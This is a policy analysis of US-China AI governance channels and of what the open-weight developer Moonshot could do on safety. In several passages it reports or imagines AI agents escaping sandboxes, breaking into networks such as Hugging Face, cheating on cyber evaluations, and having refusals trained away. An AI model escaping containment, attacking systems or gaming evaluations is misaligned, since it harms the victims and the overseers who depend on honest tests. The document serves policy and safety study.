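American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. China sent people from its foreign ministry, several economic and technology agencies, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government named any company among the participants.

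The two sides explained how they saw the risks of AI and were managing them. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the American side objected to China's misuse of AI, while China objected to American "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China’s readout*, added that the United Nations should lead on governing AI. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

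The talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the meeting being run by diplomats and White House staff, who lacked both the technical knowledge to assess advanced models and the authority to regulate them. That may have weakened the talks, but a new administration with different priorities might have dropped a better-staffed dialogue too.

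Before the Geneva talks, the United States had urged China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024). Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Lima in November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to the newspaper Dawn.

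Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the United States and China had stated that they would not give AI control over nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He also acknowledged that neither country had been about to do so, as Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

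The statement is also narrower than some accounts suggest. The American text covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes the statement as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a bad recommendation could mislead the person making the decision. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

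Even so, in June 2026 Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. It may be useful as a shared principle for later negotiators to cite. It places no obligations on Moonshot, because the company does not control nuclear weapons.

### Testing without China

In 2024 Britain, the United States and several other governments agreed to set up an international network of AI safety institutes without China, which the Bletchley organisers had included. The network would develop a common understanding of AI safety and share information about models' abilities and risks. Wasil and Durgin noted China's absence and that it had not announced plans for an institute of its own. China has since created CnAISDA, though not as a testing body.

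Cooperation between the institutes has produced results that others can examine. The American and British institutes have tested models together, including Kimi K3. Leaving China out made it easier for them to discuss sensitive hacking tests. But Chinese testers had no part in choosing the methods, so they have less reason to trust a bad result for a Chinese model, especially when it comes the day after an American official accuses the developer of theft.

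Britain also opened a separate AI dialogue with the Chinese government in 2025. There is no sign that it led to a testing agreement or a public commitment by any company. When UK AISI tested K3 the following year, it worked with CAISI, not a Chinese agency. The talks may have built useful contacts in private, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Scientists kept working together

Leading Chinese and Western scientists have gone further than their governments in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings that began in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. They signed a statement warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

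In 2023 they also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They wanted governments to define red lines and to be able to shut down every copy of a model that crossed one. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross those lines.

Nobody at the meetings could make a company do any of this. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so it is hard to check whether they spend the requested third of the budget on it. Shutting down every copy of a model would be impossible once its developer had published the weights.

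The scientists may still have influenced policy. Yao is now a leading figure in CnAISDA, and DeepSeek's release policy refers to red lines. But the idea of red lines was already common when DeepSeek wrote the policy, including in the Seoul commitments, so the reference does not show that the dialogues changed DeepSeek's behaviour. DeepSeek also left the release decision to its own committee, whereas the scientists had wanted companies to convince a regulator.

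American and Chinese researchers were working together on AI before their countries' presidents first discussed it at a meeting in 2023. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors, and it kept that position.

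These figures show that scientists worked together without waiting for diplomats, but not how much they still do. The paper left out its incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so the count ends around the time ChatGPT appeared and before Moonshot existed. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

A joint paper is also not evidence that anyone made a product safer. The best-known result of research across the two countries improved what AI could do. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers everywhere benefited, including American ones. Critics of cooperation can cite this as proof that knowledge spreads, and supporters can reply that it spread in both directions.

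### Which features went with results?

| Precedent | Who took part | What they shared or agreed | Could anyone check? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, early 1960s | US and Soviet governments | Basic lock designs | No | The Soviet Union later had locks, but the American contribution is unclear |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | US and Soviet governments and scientists | How to measure nuclear tests | Yes, by measuring on site | A limit on nuclear tests came into force |
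| Nuclear laboratories, 1994–99 | US and Chinese laboratories | Ways to protect nuclear material | Partly, through visits | Joint demonstrations, then a collapse |
| Civil nuclear security before the 2008 Olympics | US laboratories and Chinese agencies | Better protection for radioactive material | Yes, at the sites where they worked together | 11 facilities became more secure |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Governments, companies and researchers | A statement about risks | There was little to check | China joined the discussion |
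| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies, one of them a Chinese frontier developer | Safety policies with limits on danger | Only whether they published a policy | Several Western companies published one |
| Geneva, 2024 | US and Chinese officials | Nothing formal | There was nothing to check | The talks lapsed |
| Lima, 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No | Nothing visible |
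| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Scientists | Red lines and more spending on safety | Hardly | Possible influence on policy |
| UK-China dialogue, 2025 | British and Chinese governments | No known commitment | There was nothing to check | Nothing visible |

The clearest results came when governments authorised specialists to work on a specific problem that both sides wanted to solve, such as measuring an explosion or guarding radioactive material. The officials who met in Geneva did not have enough technical knowledge, and the International Dialogues brought together experts who lacked government authority.

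People could also check the work without relying on the other side's word. The nuclear locks are an exception, but Washington was giving something away and did not need the Soviet Union to keep a promise. But an AI agreement that limited American developers would need checks more like those of 1988, because the United States could lose its lead if China cheated.

These are only ten cases, and the successful ones had several advantages at once, so nobody can tell, for instance, whether good specialists would have been enough without political support. The most successful cases also concerned nuclear technology, which governments controlled and could locate. The ten cases support starting with a narrow technical task, but they are weak evidence that a broad limit on AI would work.

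The precedents provide much less evidence about companies. Seoul comes closest to showing that an international promise can affect a company, since several Western developers published safety policies around the agreed deadline. The policies changed what these developers told the public and may have led to more careful internal testing. The change did not involve a Chinese developer withholding its weights or letting foreign testers examine a model before release, and Moonshot did not sign at Seoul.

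A case from the 1990s shows why American companies might hesitate to work with Moonshot without their government's approval. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, used Chinese rockets to launch satellites, and investigators later accused them of passing on sensitive technology. Hecker recounts the claim that Loral's violation helped China make its rockets, and by extension its missiles, more reliable. Loral paid a $14 million fine and Hughes paid $32 million. An AI company that helped Moonshot make Kimi more reliable could face a similar accusation, even if both companies meant only to make it safer.

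## Which official channels exist now, and can companies take part?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, through which each government could warn the other of a serious event involving an AI system. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working. Moonshot is not a member of the dialogue and has no published way to send a report through the channel. It was reportedly invited to speak at the UN Security Council in September, but there is no sign that it did.

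### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao thought it remarkable that the world's two leading AI powers had held no such talks for more than two years, since the Geneva meeting of May 2024. However, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two leaders discussed a dialogue in May but did not formalise it.

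By 21 July, US and Chinese officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 22 July, the White House accused Moonshot of distillation. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the talks would be the first official ones devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office, and that Bessent would lead them for the United States.

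On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in about two months. Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

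Beijing publicly described the same meeting differently, presenting AI as one item on a trade agenda that included tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. China's Ministry of Commerce said that He and Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, and that follow-up would go through the same consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also described the AI talks as part of the trade round.

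This arrangement has an advantage over Geneva because the trade teams meet often and both leaders want results from them. But if the trade truce breaks down when it expires on 10 January 2027, the AI talks could stop too. Either government could also try to exchange a safety promise for a concession on tariffs or chips, a risk de La Bruyère and Picarsic warned about.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that in 2024 China treated the AI talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had climate talks. The American side saw them mainly as a national security and technology issue. Both governments have now put economic officials, Bessent and He, in charge. They can speak for their leaders, but they would need specialists from bodies such as CAISI and CAICT to compare methods of testing a model.

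### What the two governments announced

Xi's state visit to the United States ran from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stated that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House published its list of results, which included the dialogue and the incident channel, and China published its own list the next day. The paper was still right in one respect, because the two governments issued separate statements rather than a joint one.

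The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It sets up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American text also provides for a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

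China's Foreign Ministry issued a single page with few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The page also included a communication mechanism for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. The Chinese news outlet Caixin put the incident channel in the headline of its report on the summit's eight points of consensus, so Beijing was not downplaying it.

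The two texts agree on the main points but differ over what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese reports kept using the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. The White House seems to mean AI in general, so the new name shouldn't narrow the channel. But during an emergency, an official could argue that a model like K3 is not superintelligent and that no warning was due. A working channel would need the same definition in both languages.

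The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. If an AI agent shut down part of a power grid, military officers might be the first to suspect an attack, and they would be using a different line from the one for AI incidents. Someone would have to decide which line to use first, or make sure that a message on one reached the people monitoring the other.

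### Did the November meeting take place?

After New York, Bessent expected senior officials from both countries to meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and how to communicate during an incident, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, gave November as the deadline for the next exchange. On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times.

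Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over AI chips. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

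Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counted an agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements. At one point he said humans had to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that the rule covered only "major" military operations. A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would break the first version but might be allowed under the second. The Chinese account doesn't mention military AI, so there is no shared wording to show which version was agreed. Either would go further than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

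A third account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but doesn't specify them. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's interview confirms this agreement.

Xinhua and Bessent also mention no separate session of the AI dialogue and no working incident channel. The omission matters because both governments were publicizing progress that week. On the day of the summit, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that a new US-China trade board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. A first full session on AI would have been bigger news. The leaders' conversation most likely took the place of the promised session, though officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

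### How would an incident channel work?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. In his view, the two countries need only admit that they share weaknesses, without having to trust each other first. He told Lim and Kok that designated contact points, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents would help each side work out what had happened and what the other intended. The two governments have published none of these.

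An invented example shows what they would have to decide. Suppose Moonshot is testing a new Kimi agent in Beijing, and the agent finds a way onto the internet and starts breaking into hospital computers in Ohio.

They would first need a rule for when to send a warning. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent told CNBC he wanted protocols covering rogue agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. The Ohio case would involve a rogue agent, and its developer could notice the escape. A criminal gang attacking the same hospitals with a downloaded copy of K3 would be a non-state actor. Moonshot could not see that attack, so any warning would have to come from a victim or the company whose servers the gang was using.

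It is hard to decide which incidents should require a warning to the other government. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so if every agent that broke its instructions required a warning, officials might get so many that they stopped reading them. If warnings required proven damage abroad, they would often come too late. That rule also would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, where both the developer and the victim were American. Yet OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and Chinese users of that software could have been exposed to it. A better rule might be to warn the other government whenever an incident could plausibly spread to its networks.

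A channel also needs people to send and answer warnings. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. If Bessent and He agree to a channel, its staff would have to be on duty at all hours, understand a technical report and have permission to reply without waiting for their superiors. Neither government has said which agency will staff it.

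The warning to the Americans would need to include when the agent escaped, which machines it had reached, whether it was still active and how to block it. It should also cover whether Beijing believed the escape was an accident. The flaw the agent was exploiting might be the most useful detail, but it is also the most sensitive, because the receiving government could use it for its own hacking before anyone repaired it. A sender could reduce that risk by first giving the internet addresses the agent was working from, so that the hospitals could cut it off, and describing the flaw once a repair was ready.

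The Americans would have to confirm they had received the message, alert the hospitals and report back what the agent was doing there. They would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. A government that had launched a real attack could use the channel to call it an accident and buy time. Logs of the agent's instructions and actions would make an honest warning easier to believe, although a government could forge them. Using the channel for minor incidents first would also help, because each side could learn how reliable the other's reports usually are.

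All of this would have to happen fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through UK AISI's hardest practice network took a little over five hours. If a warning took that long to pass between offices, a model of similar ability could finish its attack before the warning arrived.

So far the governments have said publicly only that they will have a channel between them for AI incidents. They appear not to have decided how serious an incident must be to require a warning, which agencies will be responsible, what a warning will contain, or what the government receiving it must do. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the channel an easy way to build confidence but questions whether the two countries will use it effectively.

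### How would a company's report get there?

In the Ohio example, Moonshot's engineers would know about the escape before either government did. Lim and Kok call the lack of private-sector involvement an important gap in the proposal. The gap affects American companies too. If OpenAI's agents entered a Chinese network, OpenAI would know first, but the warning would have to come from Washington.

Without a published procedure, Moonshot would most likely report to a Chinese regulator, which would pass the report to whichever office runs the Chinese end of the channel. That office would contact its American counterpart, which would alert a cybersecurity agency, and the agency would alert the hospitals. Each office could delay, soften or withhold the report.

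Moonshot would also have reasons to keep quiet. Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States, and in July he threatened Moonshot with sanctions, which his own department would impose. A frank report of a dangerous escape could be used as evidence for blacklisting the company. Bessent has said that OpenAI's managers, rather than a swarm of agents, were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and that laboratories must answer for what they do. That principle is sensible, but a company that expects punishment for an incident will be slower to report it. The two governments could agree not to use a prompt warning against the company that gave it, but still penalize carelessness they discover in other ways.

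Because K3's weights are open, a company in Singapore can run the model on its own server. That company can then see what the model is doing, but Moonshot can't. Moonshot could still help by explaining the model's weaknesses or checking whether its own copy behaves the same way. The host would need a way to reach Moonshot's engineers, and a channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't provide one. Such a channel also wouldn't have covered UK AISI's incident in July, which began in a British test.

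Companies could fill part of this gap. Software firms routinely tell each other privately about security flaws, and Moonshot could publish an emergency contact for anyone who finds Kimi attacking a network. Defenders would get technical facts faster this way than through diplomatic channels. But a company can't assure the American government that China did not intend an attack, so governments would still need the official channel.

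### The Security Council meeting

The UN Security Council met on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began, to discuss AI and international security. France, then president of the council, called the meeting. The council held its first debate on AI in 2023, according to Zhang.

Reports before the meeting suggested that Chinese companies would speak. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters story based on two unnamed people who expected DeepSeek to speak, though not its founder, Liang Wenfeng. One of them said that several other Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had also been invited, and warned that the plans could change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot answered Reuters' questions. A day later, Zhang reported that Moonshot was expected to speak, not just that it had been invited.

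Almost certainly, neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot addressed the council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes speeches by Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the same four whom 尚 and 谭 listed. Chinese experts whom Zhang quoted had already welcomed the invitations as a sign of Chinese companies' growing role in AI governance, so Xinhua, China's state news agency, would very likely have reported a speech by either company. An employee may have attended without speaking, but there is no published evidence of this.

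Nobody has publicly explained why. The companies may have declined because they had little to gain from answering questions about distillation two weeks after the American advisory. Beijing may have preferred its ambassador to speak for China, or the invitations may have come too late. Sending invitations earlier for future meetings would help if timing was the problem, but not if Beijing had refused permission.

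All four speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents, though they disagreed about much else. Bengio called for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

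These proposals would supply much of what the US-China channel lacks. A common definition would help governments decide when to send a warning, and traces would help the receiver judge whether the warning was truthful. As Xinhua reports the four proposals, only Altman's would bring technical experts and infrastructure operators into the exchange alongside governments. Delangue's would be awkward for Moonshot because the traces from a downloaded copy of Kimi belong to whoever is running it.

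On other matters the speakers had different priorities. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as the three main threats, and wanted agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. Amodei repeated his call for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. He also wanted common standards for testing models, and systems that would let states assess the most capable models and verify each other's commitments.

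Delangue was the most sympathetic to Moonshot's approach. He argued that the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, which could let attackers outmatch defenders or a few companies and countries outmatch the rest. He therefore wanted wider use of open-source AI and warned companies against keeping increasingly capable systems entirely private. Moonshot and DeepSeek were absent, so the case for open models came from an American company that hosts them. No developer had to explain to the council how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

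尚 and 谭 report that the governments were further apart. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and urged countries to write common rules at the UN. Britain stressed transparency from AI companies and preparation for accidents. The United States rejected a pause. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus, which would exclude both Moonshot and OpenAI.

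Xinhua reported no decision by the council. The five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can each veto a resolution, so the council is unlikely to adopt binding rules while they disagree this much. The council can still hear from companies, and France showed that the country holding the presidency can put them on the programme.

### China's organisation and Britain's plan

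China launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026. Chatham House counts all 29 founding members as Global South countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly by adding more Global South countries.

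Much of China's offer to these countries is help with using AI. Its plans include about 5,000 training places at cooperation centres run through groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. At the launch, Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure. If WAICO turned these proposals into a programme, it could reach many governments that have no testing institute.

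WAICO's members are states, and companies have no defined role in it, but Moonshot still matters to the project. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI governance would get little support without impressive Chinese models that people in many countries use, and Moonshot showed K3 at its own stand at the Shanghai AI conference that July. Officials and companies in WAICO countries may well run Kimi from the published weights, without the filters on Moonshot's servers. Moonshot could make a practical contribution by teaching them to add their own filters and watch for misuse.

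However, such training would not show outsiders how dangerous Kimi is, and WAICO doesn't connect Moonshot with the American and British testers who have learned the most about it. A safety standard written only by WAICO's members would also leave out the United States, where the most capable models come from.

Britain's proposal could include both the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

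The G20 includes the United States, China and several of WAICO's founders, so China would already have a place in the negotiations, whereas it would have to ask for one in a club of democracies. But the G20 works by consensus, and the American government has opposed international controls on AI. A text that both countries can accept may be as general as the Bletchley Declaration.

The compact is still a plan for governments, and Moonshot has nothing to sign. But disclosure and independent checks would depend heavily on developers, because they hold the information and the unreleased models. If Britain wants those parts to work, it will have to consult companies while drafting the text. A lack of time may have kept some Chinese developers from signing at Seoul, so inviting them early would at least test how much they want to take part.

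### Where Moonshot could take part today

| Channel | Who takes part | What Moonshot could do now |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Officials led by Bessent and He | Brief Chinese officials before a meeting |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments, once it is working | Report an incident to Chinese regulators and ask them to pass it on |
| UN Security Council | 15 member states and the speakers they invite | Speak at a future meeting, if invited and if Beijing doesn't object |
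| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member states | Offer safety training to the members' Kimi users |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, if negotiations begin in 2027 | Send proposals to the British government |

Moonshot could represent itself directly only at the UN or in a submission to Britain. In the two US-China channels, it depends on Chinese officials to pass on its information and on American officials to believe it. Those officials could change this without a new treaty by inviting engineers from Moonshot and an American developer to work through a hypothetical incident together at one technical session of the dialogue. The exercise would show how long a warning takes to arrive, and neither company would have to reveal how it trains its models.

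## What could Moonshot be asked to do, and how could it be checked?

Moonshot could publish safety results, report serious incidents and lend unreleased models to outside testers without giving competitors much they could use. It could also promise not to release the weights of models above a certain level of danger. But outsiders would discover a breach only once the weights were online, so that promise depends on testing before release. Limits on training would be the most intrusive request and the hardest to verify.

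### Where can rivals safely work together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, examines what harm cooperation could do in four areas of technical work. Joint work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, or help a rival in particular. It might also reveal secrets, such as weak points in a country's networks, or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage.

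| Area of joint work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

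Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. The main danger is that governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour themselves.

Verification means confirming a claim a developer has already made, so it needn't reveal anything new about how to build a model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees its security measures, and a partner could hide a flaw in the checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

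Evaluations are riskier because testers look for the most a model can do, and the techniques they use can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge also contain expertise that governments want to protect. Shared infrastructure is risky because people can use a jointly owned computing cluster for almost anything.

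The researchers did not estimate the benefits of cooperation, so the safest topic may not be the most useful. The most important test for Kimi is of its hacking ability, and that test is among the more sensitive ones.

Siddiqui also co-led a study of what the two countries already agree on, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies, and rated the overlap on a topic as strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

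They found strong overlap on the need for reliable systems and for telling users about them, moderate overlap on evaluations, outside audits and dangerous capabilities, and weak overlap on information disclosure and risk assessments. Both countries wanted tests before and after release. American documents stressed weapons and hacking, while the Chinese think tank CAICT listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography.

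A topic can therefore be safe to discuss and still be hard to agree on. A protocol for disclosing test results would reveal few secrets, but the two countries started with different ideas of what a company should disclose. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and many of the American passages came from an executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since rescinded. China's guidance now covers loss of control in detail, so China has probably moved closer to the American documents on dangerous capabilities.

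### Publish safety results with each release

Moonshot already publishes a lot about how its models work, so adding a chapter on safety to its technical reports would be a small change. K3's weights came with a 47-page technical report, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot said the report gave full results on nearly 20 internal test sets. The company also released some of the software it used for training.

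K3.1 Pro's launch post in October came close to one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

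Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3% of these tasks and the filtered K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Before filtering, the model had gained 57 percentage points in three months, and filtering removed 9.5 of them.

The first independent result appears to have come on 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new practice networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot's own scores had shown a large jump more than six weeks earlier. That is a good reason to ask every developer to publish such scores, even if outsiders can't check them immediately.

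Moonshot would have to share its test scores and enough detail to interpret them, including how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were on. It should also report what happened after someone tried to train the model to stop refusing requests. A competitor would learn little from the scores, but more from an explanation of where the model's hacking ability came from. A developer who wanted a better hacking model could use that explanation to add the material that Moonshot removed.

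Anyone with the same test could check the scores once the weights were public. Moonshot's test is internal, so the company should also report scores on at least one public test, such as ExploitBench. Moonshot could then show the document to cautious customers and to investors ahead of its planned Hong Kong listing.

### Report serious incidents

Public records of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage, which can be wrong. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor, with a summary written by AI. It repeats the early impression that K3 escaped during a test in the UK, although an American start-up ran the test. Moonshot didn't run the test, so it couldn't have prevented this error by reporting. A reporting duty therefore has to cover testers and companies that host Kimi as well as its developer.

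Moonshot would be the first to know about incidents during training, in its offices or on its servers. It would report what the model did, what it gained access to and how the company stopped it. A rival might learn about an unrepaired software flaw from the report, or something about Moonshot's training tasks from a detailed log, but a first warning could leave out the flaw and the log.

It would be difficult to check whether Moonshot reports all its incidents, because an unreported incident may leave no public trace. Investigators could catch some attacks on outsiders by comparing Moonshot's reports with those of victims and internet companies. They would still miss an agent that escaped its test environment but stayed inside the company's systems. Detecting that kind of escape would require protected whistleblowers or inspectors with access to the logs.

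Moonshot's licence gives it some influence over the companies that run its models. Under the K3 licence, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026). The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

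Moonshot could use those agreements to require hosts to watch for attacks and report them. Large hosts have reason to comply because they have contracts and reputations to protect, though a criminal with a private copy would ignore the licence. Moonshot would learn early how its models fail when others run them, information it otherwise gives up when it publishes the weights.

### Let outsiders test before the weights go out

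For this request, Moonshot would give testers access to the model itself. They could use it through Moonshot's servers, but running a copy on their own machines with the filters off would be better, because people who download the model will have it in that form.

An open-weight developer risks less than OpenAI or Anthropic would by giving outside testers its model weights before release. If a tester leaked Kimi's weights a week early, Moonshot would have been about to release them anyway. The testers have more to protect, since a government institute that sends secret hacking tasks to Moonshot's servers may be showing them to Moonshot. Running the model on their own servers would solve that problem too. Moonshot would still have to trust the testers not to leak a model that it then decided to withhold.

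### What could testers have done in eleven days?

K3's release shows how this might work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced on 16 July that customers could use K3 immediately and would be able to download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only ExploitBench and ten attempts on The Last Ones, their practice network. With a copy of the weights on 16 July, they could probably also have quickly checked how often K3 refused harmful requests, whether it resisted being shut down, and how much it knew about biological weapons. They could also have retrained it briefly to see how easily its refusals disappeared, a test that usually requires the weights. A careful study of whether K3 helps novices do dangerous laboratory work would have taken much longer than eleven days.

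More attempts on the practice network would have been especially useful. K3 finished it once in ten attempts, whereas UK AISI / CAISI reported that the most reliable closed models had done so six or seven times. Suppose the rule had been to delay any model that finished more than 10% of its attempts. If a model's true success rate were 30%, the chance of it finishing at most one attempt in ten, and so passing, would be

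0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.15.

Such a model would therefore pass a ten-attempt test about 15% of the time. With 40 attempts, its chance of finishing four or fewer falls below 1%.

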